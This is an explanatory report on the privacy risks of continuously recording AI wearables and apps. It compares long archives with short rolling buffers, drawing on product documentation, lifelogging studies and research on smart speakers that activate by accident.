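# Privacy risks of continuously recording personal AI assistants: retention windows, rolling buffers and the trade-off with usefulness

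## What a continuously recording assistant captures and stores

A continuously recording assistant is an AI assistant that records sound, video or screen activity without needing a request each time, so that it can recall events or offer advice. People wear these assistants as watches, pendants or glasses, or run them as apps on a phone or computer. For example, Maria wears a recording pendant when she meets her friend Tom in a café. They talk for forty minutes about the flat she wants to rent, Tom's upcoming back operation and a birthday dinner on the 14th. That evening, Maria finds a new entry on her phone with a title, a five-line summary, a reminder to book a table and a note that she is looking for a flat.

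Maria is the wearer, the person who owns the assistant and switches it on, even if it runs on a laptop. Tom is a bystander, as is anyone else whose speech, image or affairs the assistant captures. The provider is the company that makes the assistant or runs the servers that process its data. Tom may not know that the entry exists. What the entry can reveal about either of them depends on how the sound was processed between the café table and the phone.

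### From the microphone to the answer

Omi, a pendant whose code is public, is a well-documented example. *Storing Conversations & Memories*, Omi's guide for programmers, lists every record created from a conversation. Most other products work similarly, though the details differ.

Omi's pendant has two microphones and picks up every voice in range unless the wearer restricts it to their own voice. Smart glasses can capture much more. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists cameras, inertial sensors, eye trackers and physiological sensors among the parts that now fit into a frame.

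A detector then checks whether there is anything to process. The newest Apple Watches run a small model that detects whether people are speaking nearby but transcribes nothing, according to the passages of Apple's privacy paper in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*. Meta's smart glasses are more restrictive, as their voice assistant starts when it detects a wake word such as "Hey Meta" or when the wearer presses the touchpad. The glasses therefore don't record continuously in the full sense, although accidental activations still produce recordings.

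Sound that passes the detector enters a temporary buffer. The Apple Watch uses a rolling buffer, in which new sound overwrites the oldest. This buffer is in a hardware-isolated processor, a part of the chip whose data the operating system, apps and wearer cannot read. Omi's pendant sends its audio to the phone over Bluetooth, and devices with their own storage can record without a phone and upload later.

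Omi's phone app streams audio to the company's servers, and Deepgram, a speech-to-text service, transcribes it in segments. Each segment carries its start and end times, a speaker label that separates one person's words from another's, a flag showing whether the device's owner was speaking, and an identifier if the system has matched the voice to a known person.

When the conversation ends, a language model writes the title and summary and picks out tasks and calendar events. It also extracts up to four facts about the wearer, each about 15 words at most, which Omi calls memories. Its instructions are to skip mundane matters such as eating and commuting, and to keep only what would be worth telling someone.

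The system then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage or image, so that a search can find similar items. Omi embeds the title, summary, tasks and events, but not the full transcript, because it is too large. It stores the names of people mentioned, the topics and the dates alongside the embedding.

All of this goes into a long-term store. Omi's conversation record has fields for the transcript, audio files, photographs and location, including latitude, longitude and street address. The memories form a second collection, each linked to its source conversation. When Maria asks a month later which restaurant Tom recommended, a chat model searches the store and answers from what it retrieves.

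Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, write the same loop for smart glasses as a function. In words, it reads:

(feedback, new state, action) = F(recent observations, old state, user's intent; device limits)

The observations cover only a recent stretch of time. Anything older can affect an answer only through the state, which includes the system's personal memory. A retention rule therefore governs what information may pass from the observations into the state and how long it may stay there. Zhang and colleagues define the designer's goal as maximizing expected usefulness within limits on delay, energy, heat, social disruption and privacy risk. Much of the disagreement over these products concerns how much privacy risk to allow.

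### Raw recordings and derived records

A raw recording is the captured sound, video or screen image. A derived record is anything the system computes from a raw recording and keeps, such as a transcript, a summary, an extracted fact or an embedding. The raw recording of the café would contain Tom's tone of voice, his hesitations and perhaps the couple at the next table. The summary loses most of that, but it is much faster to search. Someone can find the word "operation" in a year of summaries within a second, without having to listen to a year of untranscribed sound.

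| Step | What exists | Kind | When it can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and detector | A moment of sound | Raw | At once, if nobody is speaking |
| Temporary buffer | Seconds of sound, or hours on a device that uploads later | Raw | On overwriting, or right after transcription |
| Transcription | Text with times and speaker labels | Derived | As soon as the summary exists |
| Structuring | Summary, tasks, extracted facts | Derived | After a set period, or when the wearer deletes them |
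| Embedding | Numbers, with names, topics and dates | Derived | When the provider clears the search index |
| Long-term store | Whatever the provider has kept | Both | At the end of a set period, or on request |
| Answering | Chat history, copies in connected apps | Derived | Separately in each place |

Deleting data at one step does not automatically delete it at the others. Omi gives programmers separate commands for deleting conversations and memories. It creates a conversation's embedding once and does not update it if the conversation is later reprocessed. Conversations without useful content are, in Omi's words, "marked discarded rather than deleted". Apps that the wearer has installed can receive the data at each stage and may keep their own copies. Deletion residue is information that someone can still recover from such leftovers after the original record is gone.

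Some designs discard the raw recording so early that there is hardly anything to delete. In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), a device-forensics practitioner distinguishes a company that does not store the recording from a design in which "a recording never technically exists". If Apple's description is accurate, an examiner with full access to the watch would find no audio file, only the text the wearer kept. The practitioner has spent years recovering data from devices whose makers swore they stored nothing, and so treats Apple's description as a claim to verify.

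### Retention windows

A retention window is how long a system keeps a given kind of data before deleting it. A product usually has several, though people often speak as if it had only one.

Meta stores voice recordings and transcripts from its AI glasses for up to one year by default, according to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025). If its systems detect that the wearer activated the assistant by accident, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detecting the mistake. An undetected accidental recording can be kept for the full year. Looki, which makes a wearable for personal memory, keeps the copy that a wearer uploads for AI analysis for 24 hours and then deletes it. Material that the wearer does not upload remains on the device, with no stated time limit.

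Apple's watch has at least four retention windows. It deletes audio as soon as the chip has processed it. A double press shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, which disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims. The wearer can set conversation summaries to delete automatically after up to seven days, and anything the wearer saves stays until the wearer removes it. The claim that "the watch deletes your data immediately" is therefore true only of the audio.

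### How much room a day of speech takes

A common audio format for speech recognition uses 16,000 samples a second at two bytes each, or 32,000 bytes a second before compression. If someone talked the whole time at 150 words a minute, with an average of six bytes a word, the transcript would take up 15 bytes a second.

| Span | Raw sound | Transcript of nonstop talk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 480 kB | 0.2 kB |
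| 15 minutes | 29 MB | 14 kB |
| 16-hour day | 1.8 GB | 0.9 MB |
| One year of such days | 670 GB | 315 MB |

A transcript is about two thousand times smaller than the raw audio. At 16 hours of speech a day, a year of transcripts would take up less space than three hours of raw audio, and the real figure is lower because nobody is within earshot of talk for that long each day. Battery life also limits recording. Omi says its pendant lasts 10 to 14 hours per charge, which amounts to 1.2 to 1.6 GB of audio.

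Even the largest number in the table fits on a one-terabyte drive, an ordinary size for a laptop. Speech compression at 24 kilobits a second reduces a year of audio to about 63 GB, so a phone with 256 GB of free space could hold four years. High-definition video, at a typical rate of 5 megabits a second, takes up 36 GB for a 16-hour day and 13 terabytes for a year. Cost and battery life therefore still limit how much video a camera can keep, though they no longer limit the storage of sound and text.

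Any limit on stored speech must therefore come from a rule or the product's design. The usual rule is data minimisation, which means that a company should collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. European data protection law requires this. In product design, it can mean transcribing on the phone, as the conversation app Hedy does by default, or shortening text before it leaves the phone. Apple aims to condense a transcript to less than half its length, dropping filler words and signs of tone, before its servers summarise it. Omi caps memories at four per conversation but also keeps the full transcript, so the cap limits what the assistant highlights, not what is stored.

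How much a provider can keep under the minimisation principle also depends heavily on how it words the purpose. A reminder to book a table needs only one line of text, but if the purpose is to answer any question about any past day, almost everything is necessary and minimisation rules out very little.

### The products of late 2026

Pendants come closest to recording everything. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) describes Bee, a $49.99 device that records all it hears and has a mute button; Friend, a $129 companion that listens constantly and sends unprompted messages; and Omi, which costs $89. Apple's two conversation features for its watch, Siri Recap and Live Rewind, were close to release. They reached developers in the first beta of watchOS 27.3 (Six Colors, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026), and *5 iOS 27.3 changes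 coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still listed them as forthcoming on 22 November.

Smart glasses are becoming common in public faster than other such devices. Gao and colleagues cite market research showing that shipments of models without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in each half of 2025. Most of these activate only on command. A Meta model that would monitor its surroundings continuously was still in development in mid-2026, according to TechRadar's *Meta's super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works*. Glasses have also drawn the strongest opposition. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports privacy lawsuits and restrictions in several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon.

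Other assistants need no special hardware. Omi's app can record calls and meetings through the microphone of a phone or Mac, and Hedy offers live advice during conversations. Omi's developers also advertise an AI that "sees your screen" as well as listening. Recording the screen captures the emails, photographs and messages of people who are not present.

### Who may come to harm, and who may gain access

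The wearer has the most data at stake because the device records them every day. Unlike Tom, though, the wearer chose the device and can read and delete the entries. Details of Tom's operation may stay in Maria's account for years, and if the two meet often, Omi's software can build a private profile of his voice before anyone has attached a name to it. The forensics practitioner's main criticism of Apple's design is that it carefully protects the wearer's data but gives the other person in the conversation no say.

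Four kinds of people might obtain what the assistant has kept. The provider and its contractors often hold it already. Omi stores conversations on its servers, shares data with service providers under confidentiality agreements and may disclose it where the law requires, while Meta has trained reviewers listen to some recordings after altering the pitch. By default, as of May 2026, Omi keeps transcripts and memories as plain text that anyone with access to the database can read. An optional setting encrypts them, though the title and summary are not among the fields it covers. (Omi's product page lists encryption of stored data as a standard feature, which may refer to the disks and not to the individual records.)

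A court can order the provider or the wearer to hand over records. It can also impose a legal hold, which is a duty to preserve data that the provider would otherwise delete. Thieves may take the device or break into the servers, where one intrusion can expose many wearers' records. A partner, parent or flatmate needs no technical skill if the phone is unlocked or a shared tablet is signed in to the wearer's account. For Tom, access by someone in Maria's household may be the most likely and the most awkward, because they probably know him.

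### Four views of what to keep

Supporters of a long archive would keep recordings or full transcripts for years, because nobody can tell in advance which conversation will matter. Others prefer a short rolling buffer that deletes everything within seconds or minutes unless the wearer deliberately saves it. Some would keep text summaries and discard the audio, because they think the gist is enough to jog a memory and the recording causes most of the harm. The strictest would not let the assistant capture anything until the people present have agreed, even if it deletes the data afterwards.

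These positions rest partly on values and partly on facts that someone can check. How much more helpful is an assistant that can look back a year instead of a day? After a record is deleted, does the information remain in summaries, embeddings or copies? Who obtains stored recordings in practice, and do providers keep their promises to delete them? Does a short window help Tom, whose words the assistant may have transcribed before the window closed? Would it be better to delete by content, removing the record of the back operation and keeping that of the dinner, than to delete everything at the same age?

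## The case for keeping a long archive

People can't predict which details of a conversation they will need later, and supporters of a long archive think this is reason enough to reject early deletion. When Tom tells Maria about his back operation, the surgeon's name is a passing detail to her. If her mother needs the same operation in the spring, Maria will want that name, and an assistant that deleted the conversation after a day can't help her.

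Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006) spent five years trying to store one man's whole life on a computer. In *MyLifeBits*, they explain that they could not predict when they would need an old bill or a business card, so "the easiest and safest thing is to simply keep it all". They wrote of the experience, "We never regret capturing; but we often regret not capturing more."

Suppose Maria has ten conversations a day and only one in 500 will ever matter again. In a year she'll have 3,650 conversations, of which about seven will matter, and she can't tell beforehand which. Supporters of long archives add that she can delete a recording later but can't restore one that's gone. Gemmell and colleagues made a similar argument about clutter, saying that better software could filter out the dull items afterwards.

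The argument is weaker on cost. *Realizing Memex*, a 2008 manifesto by Bell, Gemmell and Lueder, called the cost of storing and copying digital information negligible. It also claimed that information about a person has "superlinear" value, meaning its value grows faster than its quantity, and that this value exceeds the cost of acquiring and keeping it. That may be true if disks are the only expense. But if the risk of exposure is included, the same comparison counts against keeping the archive. A few of those 3,650 conversations could do Tom real harm, Maria can't tell which, and nobody can take back a leaked recording.

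### Patterns that take weeks to appear

Some useful facts emerge only across many recordings. Suppose Maria has a migraine every ten days on average and wonders whether they follow short nights. A seven-day window covers 0.7 migraines on average, and if the attacks come at random, about half of all weeks contain none. Recording even twelve attacks takes about four months. Changes in a parent's memory, or in how often two friends quarrel, can take longer to detect.

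One kind of record can also make another easier to find. Gemmell and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers only that they looked at a document while visiting Boston. They can find the date of the trip in a location log, then find the document's name in their computer's activity log for that date. Each added log gives the searcher another place to start, which is the best reason to believe the "superlinear" claim.

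This argument supports keeping a long history, but not necessarily the recordings themselves. Twelve dated lines reading "migraine, slept five hours" would answer Maria's question. She would need the original audio only if she later thought of a cause that nobody had written down.

### From MyLifeBits to the memory prosthesis

Lifelogging is the practice of recording one's daily life to look back on it. Its advocates usually trace it to the Memex, an imaginary desk for storing all of a person's books, records and letters, which the American engineer Vannevar Bush described in 1945. Microsoft's MyLifeBits project began in 2001 and used Gordon Bell, one of its researchers, as the test case. Besides his scanned papers, the software captured web pages, phone calls, chats, keystrokes and mouse clicks. By November 2005, Bell's store held 245,371 items in 108 GB, including 97,271 emails and 70,918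 web pages.

The team used the archive to answer questions that nobody had planned for. They found the model of a tile from an old renovation in the contractor's invoice, and identified a half-forgotten colleague by searching for letters about "storage". When a disk failure destroyed four months of one author's saved web pages, the loss felt like "having one's memories taken away". But the team admitted that the collection was too large for its owner to remember what was in it, so he would never search for much of it. To remedy this, they installed a screensaver that showed random photographs and video clips. Before that, they had almost never watched the videos.

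*An Audio-Based Personal Memory Aid*, by Vemuri, Schmandt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a device closer to today's pendants. Their "memory prosthesis" was a pocket computer that recorded conversations and sent them to a server, where software transcribed them for searching. To test the search tools, they asked 11 people 27 questions about a conference held a month earlier, which had 59 talks and about 14 hours of audio. Participants first answered from memory, with no time limit, and then had 15 minutes to work on the remaining questions with the software.

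| Condition | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| From memory alone | 74 of 106 | 70% |
| With the software, talk attended | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| With the software, talk not attended | 23 of 43 | 53% |

The 82% figure comes from only 11 attempts, and participants chose which questions to try with the software, so the comparison with unaided memory is weak, as the researchers recognised. The bottom row is more impressive because people found the answer about half the time in talks they had never heard, using transcripts in which 30 to 75% of the words were wrong.

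In a longer and more realistic test, *iRemember* (2006), Vemuri, Schmandt and Bender used about 27 hours of workplace conversations that one of them had recorded with three colleagues over two years. The colleagues later tried to answer 56 questions about what someone had said. They knew seven answers unaided and found 29 with the software, usually in about five minutes. In 13 of those 29 cases, the colleague had forgotten that the conversation took place, so without a recording they would hardly have known where to look.

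The 20 failures are less encouraging for a long archive because most involved conversations more than a year old. People searched best when they remembered roughly when a conversation had happened, but that memory fades too. The researcher who wrote the questions also knew that every answer was in the archive, whereas Maria would often search for something that isn't there.

In the earlier paper, Vemuri and colleagues wrote that the need for long-term storage was unclear and suggested deleting most recordings once a task was finished. One student who regularly used such recordings already did this, keeping conversations with an adviser only until the related paper was done. A smaller archive would be faster to search and less damaging if stolen, and people might agree more readily to being recorded if they knew when the recordings would be deleted.

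### People with impaired memory

The most persuasive case for keeping recordings concerns people who can't form lasting memories without help. SenseCam, a camera from Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory worn around the neck, takes a still picture about every 30 seconds and whenever its sensors detect a marked change in light, temperature or sound. Its best-known user is Mrs B, a 63-year-old woman. Limbic encephalitis, an inflammation deep in the brain, had damaged her hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. She usually remembered part of an important event after two days and nothing after a week.

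In the trial described in *SenseCam* (Hodges, 2006), Mrs B wore the camera at nine events she wanted to remember, and her husband listed the key points of each. Every two days for at least two weeks, he asked what she recalled, scored her answer against his list, and went through the pictures with her. Her recall nearly tripled over the two weeks. The couple then stopped looking at the pictures for one month, then two, then three, reviewing them before each of the longer gaps. At the last test she remembered 76% of the key points on average, although some of the events were 11 months old.

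The couple repeated the procedure for three events with a detailed written diary instead of pictures. Reading the diary kept her memory roughly steady, but after a month without it she remembered nothing. In a test of two events with no aid, she had forgotten everything by the fifth day. *The Use of a Wearable Camera, SenseCam, as a Pictorial Diary* (Berry, Browne and colleagues, 2006) also reports that she became less anxious in company, and quotes the couple describing sharing experiences again as a "sheer pleasure".

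This large effect comes from one patient, and her husband, who tested her, knew which aid she had used. Browne, Berry and colleagues found some support in a second patient. In *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, they report that reviewing pictures again worked better than a diary, in tests up to six months later. Many more people could benefit from milder help. *Developing a protocol using wearable cameras for memory training with older adults* gives the example of a healthy older person who remembers taking their medicine yesterday and thinks it was today.

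However, the trial supports a narrower practice than recording everything. Mrs B recorded nine chosen events, and her husband deleted the useless pictures. The benefit came from looking at the rest repeatedly, so a complete archive that nobody reviewed would not have helped her in the same way.

### Products and prototypes in 2026

Recording equipment is now cheap. Amazon relaunched the Bee wearable in October 2026 at $75. *Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026) argues that the device works because it is so simple, with a single button, and that Humane's earlier AI pin was about ten times too complicated. Pero (2026), in *You Don't Want Smart Glasses That Record Everything You Say*, liked the display and most features of the MemoMind One glasses but called their ability to record sound constantly "just creepy". Limitless, a pendant maker that Meta bought, and Microsoft Recall, which saves images of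 a PC's screen, follow the same idea. Meta is developing continuously monitoring glasses that would go further by passing what they gather about the wearer's life to an AI agent, according to *Meta could be working on always-seeing, always-hearing smart glasses* (Sarwar, 2026).

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that can save information the wearer sees and retrieve it later. It connects Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to Gemini Live, a Google model that receives the sound and about one camera image a second. When the wearer asks for something to be done, Gemini passes the job to OpenClaw, open-source software that can use a browser, email, a calendar and files. For example, the wearer can look at a hotel's welcome sheet, say "save this hotel info", and later ask for the Wi-Fi password.

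In a laboratory test with 12 people, VisionClaw was 13 to 37% faster than glasses that could not carry out tasks or a phone agent that could not see. It was no more accurate, and it often misread receipts. Those tasks lasted only minutes, so they show little about the value of an archive. The evidence on that comes from four of the researchers, who made 555 requests over 55 person-days of using the system in February and March 2026. They tested it on themselves partly because it needed access to their email, calendars and notes, and partly because of the privacy risks of recording outsiders' lives.

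One user realised during a casual conversation that it was worth keeping and said "save this conversation to memory", relying on sound the system had already captured. Others asked what they had eaten that week or when they had last visited a place. At first, users mostly asked about weather, news and products. As the stored data grew, they made more requests that depended on it, such as a briefing before a meeting that combined calendar, email and lab notes. One had imported years of Google, Facebook and other logs, and could ask "What did I do 5 years ago today?"

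Liu and colleagues see a self-reinforcing effect here, in which more use produces more data and more data makes the assistant more useful. That fits the case for a long archive, but the researchers were also adding new skills to the system and learning how to use it, and they had no comparison group using an assistant with a short memory. They also didn't record whole days. They used the system for 25.8 hours over 55 person-days, or about 28 minutes per person per day.

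They end by asking what happens if agents "accumulate the memory of our entire life". Although they find the idea attractive, they expect such an archive to be selective. Storing every raw image is impractical, so the system would have to rank memories by importance, age and relevance and compress the lower-ranked ones. They also note that forgetting has cognitive and emotional uses, and that nobody knows how total recall would affect a person.

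### How supporters answer the privacy objection

Supporters of a long archive usually accept that it is sensitive but argue that the wearer should hold it. A year of compressed speech fits on a phone, so the provider need never have a copy. Encryption protects the files if someone steals the device, and the wearer can delete anything they regret keeping. In the *iRemember* study, Vemuri and colleagues used passwords, a firewall and encryption, obtained everyone's informed consent and let people have recordings deleted. The earlier MIT device showed whether it was recording on a screen that wearers often moved to chest height, where the other person could see it.

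These measures protect better against thieves and curious employees of the provider than against courts or a partner who knows the passcode. Vemuri and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that American courts allow the authorities to search and seize personal diaries, and they expected recorded conversations to get no more protection.

"User control" can also mean less than it seems. Liu and colleagues found privacy concerns for the wearer milder than expected because "all data remains under user control". But VisionClaw sends live sound and images to Gemini, so controlling the saved memory files does not keep the raw data away from outside servers. Liu and colleagues are more worried about bystanders, who might fear that the glasses are identifying them and looking them up. Local storage doesn't address that fear, because a bystander like Tom still has no say.

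### Do people use what they keep?

Abigail Sellen, who worked at the laboratory that built SenseCam, and Steve Whittaker published the best-known criticism of lifelogging in 2010. They listed five things that a record of one's life might help with: reliving an experience, reminiscing, finding a document, reflecting on patterns and remembering to do things. They saw little evidence that lifelogs helped with any of them, as Xconomy's *Microsoft's Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate* (2010) reported.

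In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007) had 19 students wear SenseCam for two days and tested their memory after three and ten days. The pictures helped, but the researchers distinguished remembering an event, meaning mentally re-experiencing it, from knowing that it must have happened. Sellen and Whittaker later wrote that the pictures' ability to trigger real memories fell sharply within three months. For healthy people, then, an old picture may serve more as evidence that something happened than as a memory aid.

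Sellen and Whittaker also objected that people rarely open what they save. People with thousands of digital photographs never look at most of them, and people skip even an accurate record when they think they can remember without it. Few people used total capture systems apart from those who built them. Sellen and Whittaker recommended recording selectively, in situations where memory is known to fail. They noted that people have more trouble remembering what they intend to do than what has already happened, and that a timely reminder helps more with intentions than an archive does. Some years later, Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues, in *Socio-technical lifelogging*, still described the uptake of such systems as generally disappointing.

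Supporters reply that the archives of 2010 were too hard to search. Bell's team had to label photographs by hand, and Vemuri's colleagues had to guess which words the transcription software had got right. Embeddings and language models remove much of that work. *The State-of-the-Art in Lifelog Retrieval* (Tran, Bailer and colleagues, 2025) reviews three years of a contest in which teams search 18 months of one person's life, including 725,000 pictures. A typical question is how many times the person visited an outdoor market in February 2020. Most teams now search with embeddings, and a growing number also use language models, a combination the review describes as promising.

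Sellen and Whittaker had already noted that hardly anyone used meeting recorders with good search tools, so better search alone doesn't fully answer them. A stronger reply is that people no longer have to do the searching themselves. An assistant can consult the archive while answering an ordinary question, even if its owner has forgotten that the relevant conversation took place. In the VisionClaw trial, users asked the agent to recall something in 12% of requests (roughly 67 of 555), and some of those concerned only the previous day. That is more use than Sellen and Whittaker described, but all four users had helped to build the system. Benchmarks can directly measure whether answers improve as the history grows from a day to a year.

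## The case for a short rolling buffer

Supporters of a short rolling buffer argue that although Maria can't know beforehand which remarks she will need, she often finds out within minutes. Tom names his surgeon, a waiter interrupts to take their order, and when the waiter leaves, Maria can't remember the name. A device that kept only the last few minutes of sound could replay it for her. By the time she got home, the device would have recorded over everything she hadn't saved.

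A rolling buffer lets Maria hear what Tom says before she decides whether to keep it. With an ordinary recorder, she would have to guess that he was about to say something worth keeping and press the button before he spoke.

### How the buffer works

A rolling buffer, which programmers usually call a ring buffer, is a row of storage slots whose number never changes, plus a counter that marks where to write next. Suppose there are N slots, numbered 0 to N − 1, each holding d seconds of sound, and call the write position p. For each new piece of sound, the program takes two steps:

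1. It puts the piece in slot p, replacing whatever was there.
2. It changes p to (p + 1) mod N. In other words, p goes up by one, except that after the last slot it returns to 0.

The return to 0 turns the row into a ring. Once the ring is full, slot p always holds the oldest piece, so each new piece destroys the one that has been there longest. The window, W, is N × d seconds. With five slots, it looks like this:

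| After piece | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Next write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slot 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slot 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slot 2 |

To save the last k pieces, the program counts back k slots from the write position, going around the ring if necessary, and copies them to permanent storage. After writing piece 7, for example, it would save the last three pieces by copying slots 4, 0 and 1, which hold pieces 5, 6 and 7. Later writes don't overwrite the copy, so it stays until someone deletes it.

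The buffer erases old sound by recording new sound over it, so erasing stops when recording stops. If Maria pauses the device as she leaves the café, the end of the conversation could still be in the buffer at midnight, unless the program clears it or the memory loses power. Enforcing a strict time limit therefore also requires a timer that deletes sound when the limit is reached.

### The Personal Audio Loop

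In the early 2000s, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a buffer for everyday conversation and studied how people used it. Truong and Abowd describe an early version in *Personal Audio Loop*. It ran on a single computer, cut sound into four-second pieces, timestamped each one and discarded it after 15 minutes. The user could jump back 30 seconds at a time, or forward by seven seconds after going too far.

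An earlier system called Xcapture provided a "digital tape loop" of an office and could replay recent telephone conversations. Truong and Abowd wanted a buffer that stayed available as people moved around. They tried a wearable computer, whose battery lasted three to four hours, and a laboratory with ceiling microphones and floor mats that identified people by tags on their shoes.

The team later moved the system to a Motorola mobile phone, which could record for more than 12 hours on a charge. Patel, Truong, Hayes and colleagues describe this version in a chapter of Lumsden's *Handbook of Research on User Interface Design and Evaluation for Mobile Technology* (2008).

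The designers chose 15 minutes arbitrarily, according to both papers, and the phone had room for three hours. Patel and colleagues later used their diary study to argue that a buffer of up to an hour should be enough, with 15 minutes as the default. They also considered limiting the window to the time it takes to move between places with different social expectations, such as a doctor's surgery and a pub. They postponed that idea because the phone couldn't reliably detect what kind of place it was in.

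To test whether people could find information in the buffer, the researchers took 18 students and staff through a five-minute scripted conversation full of details, then asked each person to find the answers to several questions in the recording. This took 34.8 seconds on average, while the participants described aloud what they were doing. They had just heard the conversation, so they had a good idea of where to look.

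The diary study measured how often people would want such a device. Twelve people, including an estate agent, a car dealer and a full-time homemaker, saw a demonstration and then carried a pocket diary for one to three weeks, noting each time they would have liked to replay something. They recorded 109 incidents over a combined 31 weeks, or about 3.5 a week each.

| Why the person wanted the sound | Incidents | Share |
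|---|---|---|
| They had forgotten details | 36 | 33% |
| To replay it to someone who had said or heard it | 20 | 18% |
| An interruption had drawn their attention away | 18 | 17% |
| They had been distracted by another activity | 13 | 12% |
| They had known beforehand that they wanted a recording | 13 | 12% |
| To pass it on to someone who had been absent | 9 | 8% |

The fifth row is the best evidence for letting people decide afterwards whether to keep a recording. An ordinary recorder would have worked for those 13 incidents, but in most of the others the need for a recording arose only after the words were spoken.

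The evidence for a short window is weaker. The person wanted sound less than an hour old in 58% of incidents, between an hour and a day old in 36%, and more than a day old in 6%. Even a one-hour buffer would have missed 42% of the incidents, and a 15-minute buffer probably more. People may need older sound more often than these figures suggest, because the researchers had shown participants a short-term device and asked when they would have used it.

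In the deployment study, four of the diary-keepers used the phone for seven weeks, and four members of the research team used it for more than two months. Participants used it a little more than twice a week on average. They reported other occasions when they could have used it but didn't, nearly always because they had forgotten it was available. In the first four days, 60% of reported uses were to recover forgotten details.

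People also found uses that the designers hadn't expected. One played customer conversations to a trainee. Another, who drove a lot for work, spoke her medical symptoms aloud and replayed them later to copy into a health journal. One man's wife would walk up to him and say things she wanted to remember. As the training example shows, a short buffer limits how long a recording exists, but not who hears it in that time.

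Every user changed the buffer length, the size of the backward jump or both, choosing buffers of 10 to 60 minutes. Nobody used the system for more than six months. Users said they stopped mainly because it conflicted with the phone's normal functions and because carrying a second phone was a nuisance. A modern watch or phone could avoid both problems. But the study had only four users from outside the team, too few to show whether many people would want to use a buffer for years.

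### Fifteen seconds on the wrist

Live Rewind, an Apple Watch feature, shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text after a double press. At 150 words a minute, that is about 38 words, compared with 2,250 in a 15-minute window. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

According to Apple, the feature is off until the wearer turns it on, and speech recognition runs on the watch and the paired iPhone. The double press also plays an animation and a chime, which sounds even if the watch is on silent or the wearer has headphones connected. If the wearer saves the text or asks Siri a question, the text goes to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests. Saved text then syncs between the wearer's devices in encrypted form, which Apple says it cannot decrypt.

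Apple says that the watch makes no recording, whereas Fast Company Middle East says that it briefly stores conversations in buffers that it continually overwrites. The two descriptions can be reconciled. The wearer never gets an audio file, but Apple also says that Live Rewind doesn't transcribe in the background, so the watch must briefly hold some form of the last 15 seconds of sound to transcribe it on request.

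*New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) asks whether a transcription is itself "a type of saving". It is if the wearer keeps the text. Text that disappears is a much smaller risk, though a wearer could still photograph or copy it.

Apple's Live Rewind can repair fewer lapses than Georgia Tech's Personal Audio Loop because its window is shorter. A single backward jump on the Personal Audio Loop covered twice Live Rewind's entire window. Live Rewind suits a restaurant recommendation that Maria half heard, provided she reacts at once, but if the waiter talks for 20 seconds, the surgeon's name is no longer in the buffer. Live Rewind is faster to use, though. Maria can read 38 words at a glance, while people using the Personal Audio Loop needed about half a minute to find an answer.

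### How much a buffer exposes

The privacy benefit of a short window depends on how someone gets in. Let r be the capture rate, meaning the hours of sound the device records per hour of use, and let W be the window. A thief who takes the device once gets rW. An intruder who breaks in secretly and stays for time T gets the contents of the buffer on arrival, plus everything recorded afterwards:

exposure = rW + rT = r(W + T)

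For a device that records continuously, r is 1. The table assumes 16 hours of recording a day and counts only recorded time.

| Window | Taken once | Intruder stays for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 480 hours |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 480 hours |
| One year | 5,840 hours | 6,320 hours |

A single theft exposes far less from a buffer than from an archive. If an intruder stays for a month, the buffer reduces the loss by a factor of about 13, but if they stay for a year, it reduces the loss only by half, because it protects only what people said before the break-in. In both of these longer break-ins, it hardly matters whether the buffer holds 15 seconds or 15 minutes. However, the intruder has to keep copying throughout, which gives the owner or provider more chances to notice.

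These figures leave out anything the wearer has saved. If Maria saves the whole of a 15-second buffer 20 times a day, she keeps five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year. With a 15-minute buffer, and if the passages don't overlap, she keeps five hours a day, which is almost a third of everything the device records and adds up to about 1,800 hours a year.

Much of this growth is avoidable, because the program doesn't have to copy the whole buffer. If Maria selects a 30-second passage each time, 20 saves a day add up to about 60 hours a year, even with a 15-minute window. Designers can offer a longer window without creating a large archive, as long as people save only the part they need. The saved passages also need their own retention window.

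Twenty saves a day is a pessimistic assumption. Users of the Personal Audio Loop consulted it about twice a week. Even if they had saved a full 15 minutes each time, they would have kept only about 26 hours of audio a year.

### Accidental saves

The arithmetic depends on the wearer choosing what to save, but devices that respond to speech sometimes activate by mistake. The best measurements of these mistakes come from smart speakers of around 2020, which listened for a wake word such as "Alexa" before sending sound to a server.

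Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to several speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain, and used a camera to detect the lights that signal activation. They found up to 0.95 false activations an hour. Most were short, but on some devices a tenth of them lasted at least 10 seconds. The same dialogue often triggered a speaker one time but not another, so owners would have struggled to predict false activations.

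In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 speakers with television shows, news and speech recordings. Over 13 days' worth of material, they counted 197 accidental triggers for Microsoft's Cortana, 99 for "Alexa", 16 for Google's speaker and 8 for Apple's. Phrases such as "a city" could be mistaken for "Hey Siri".

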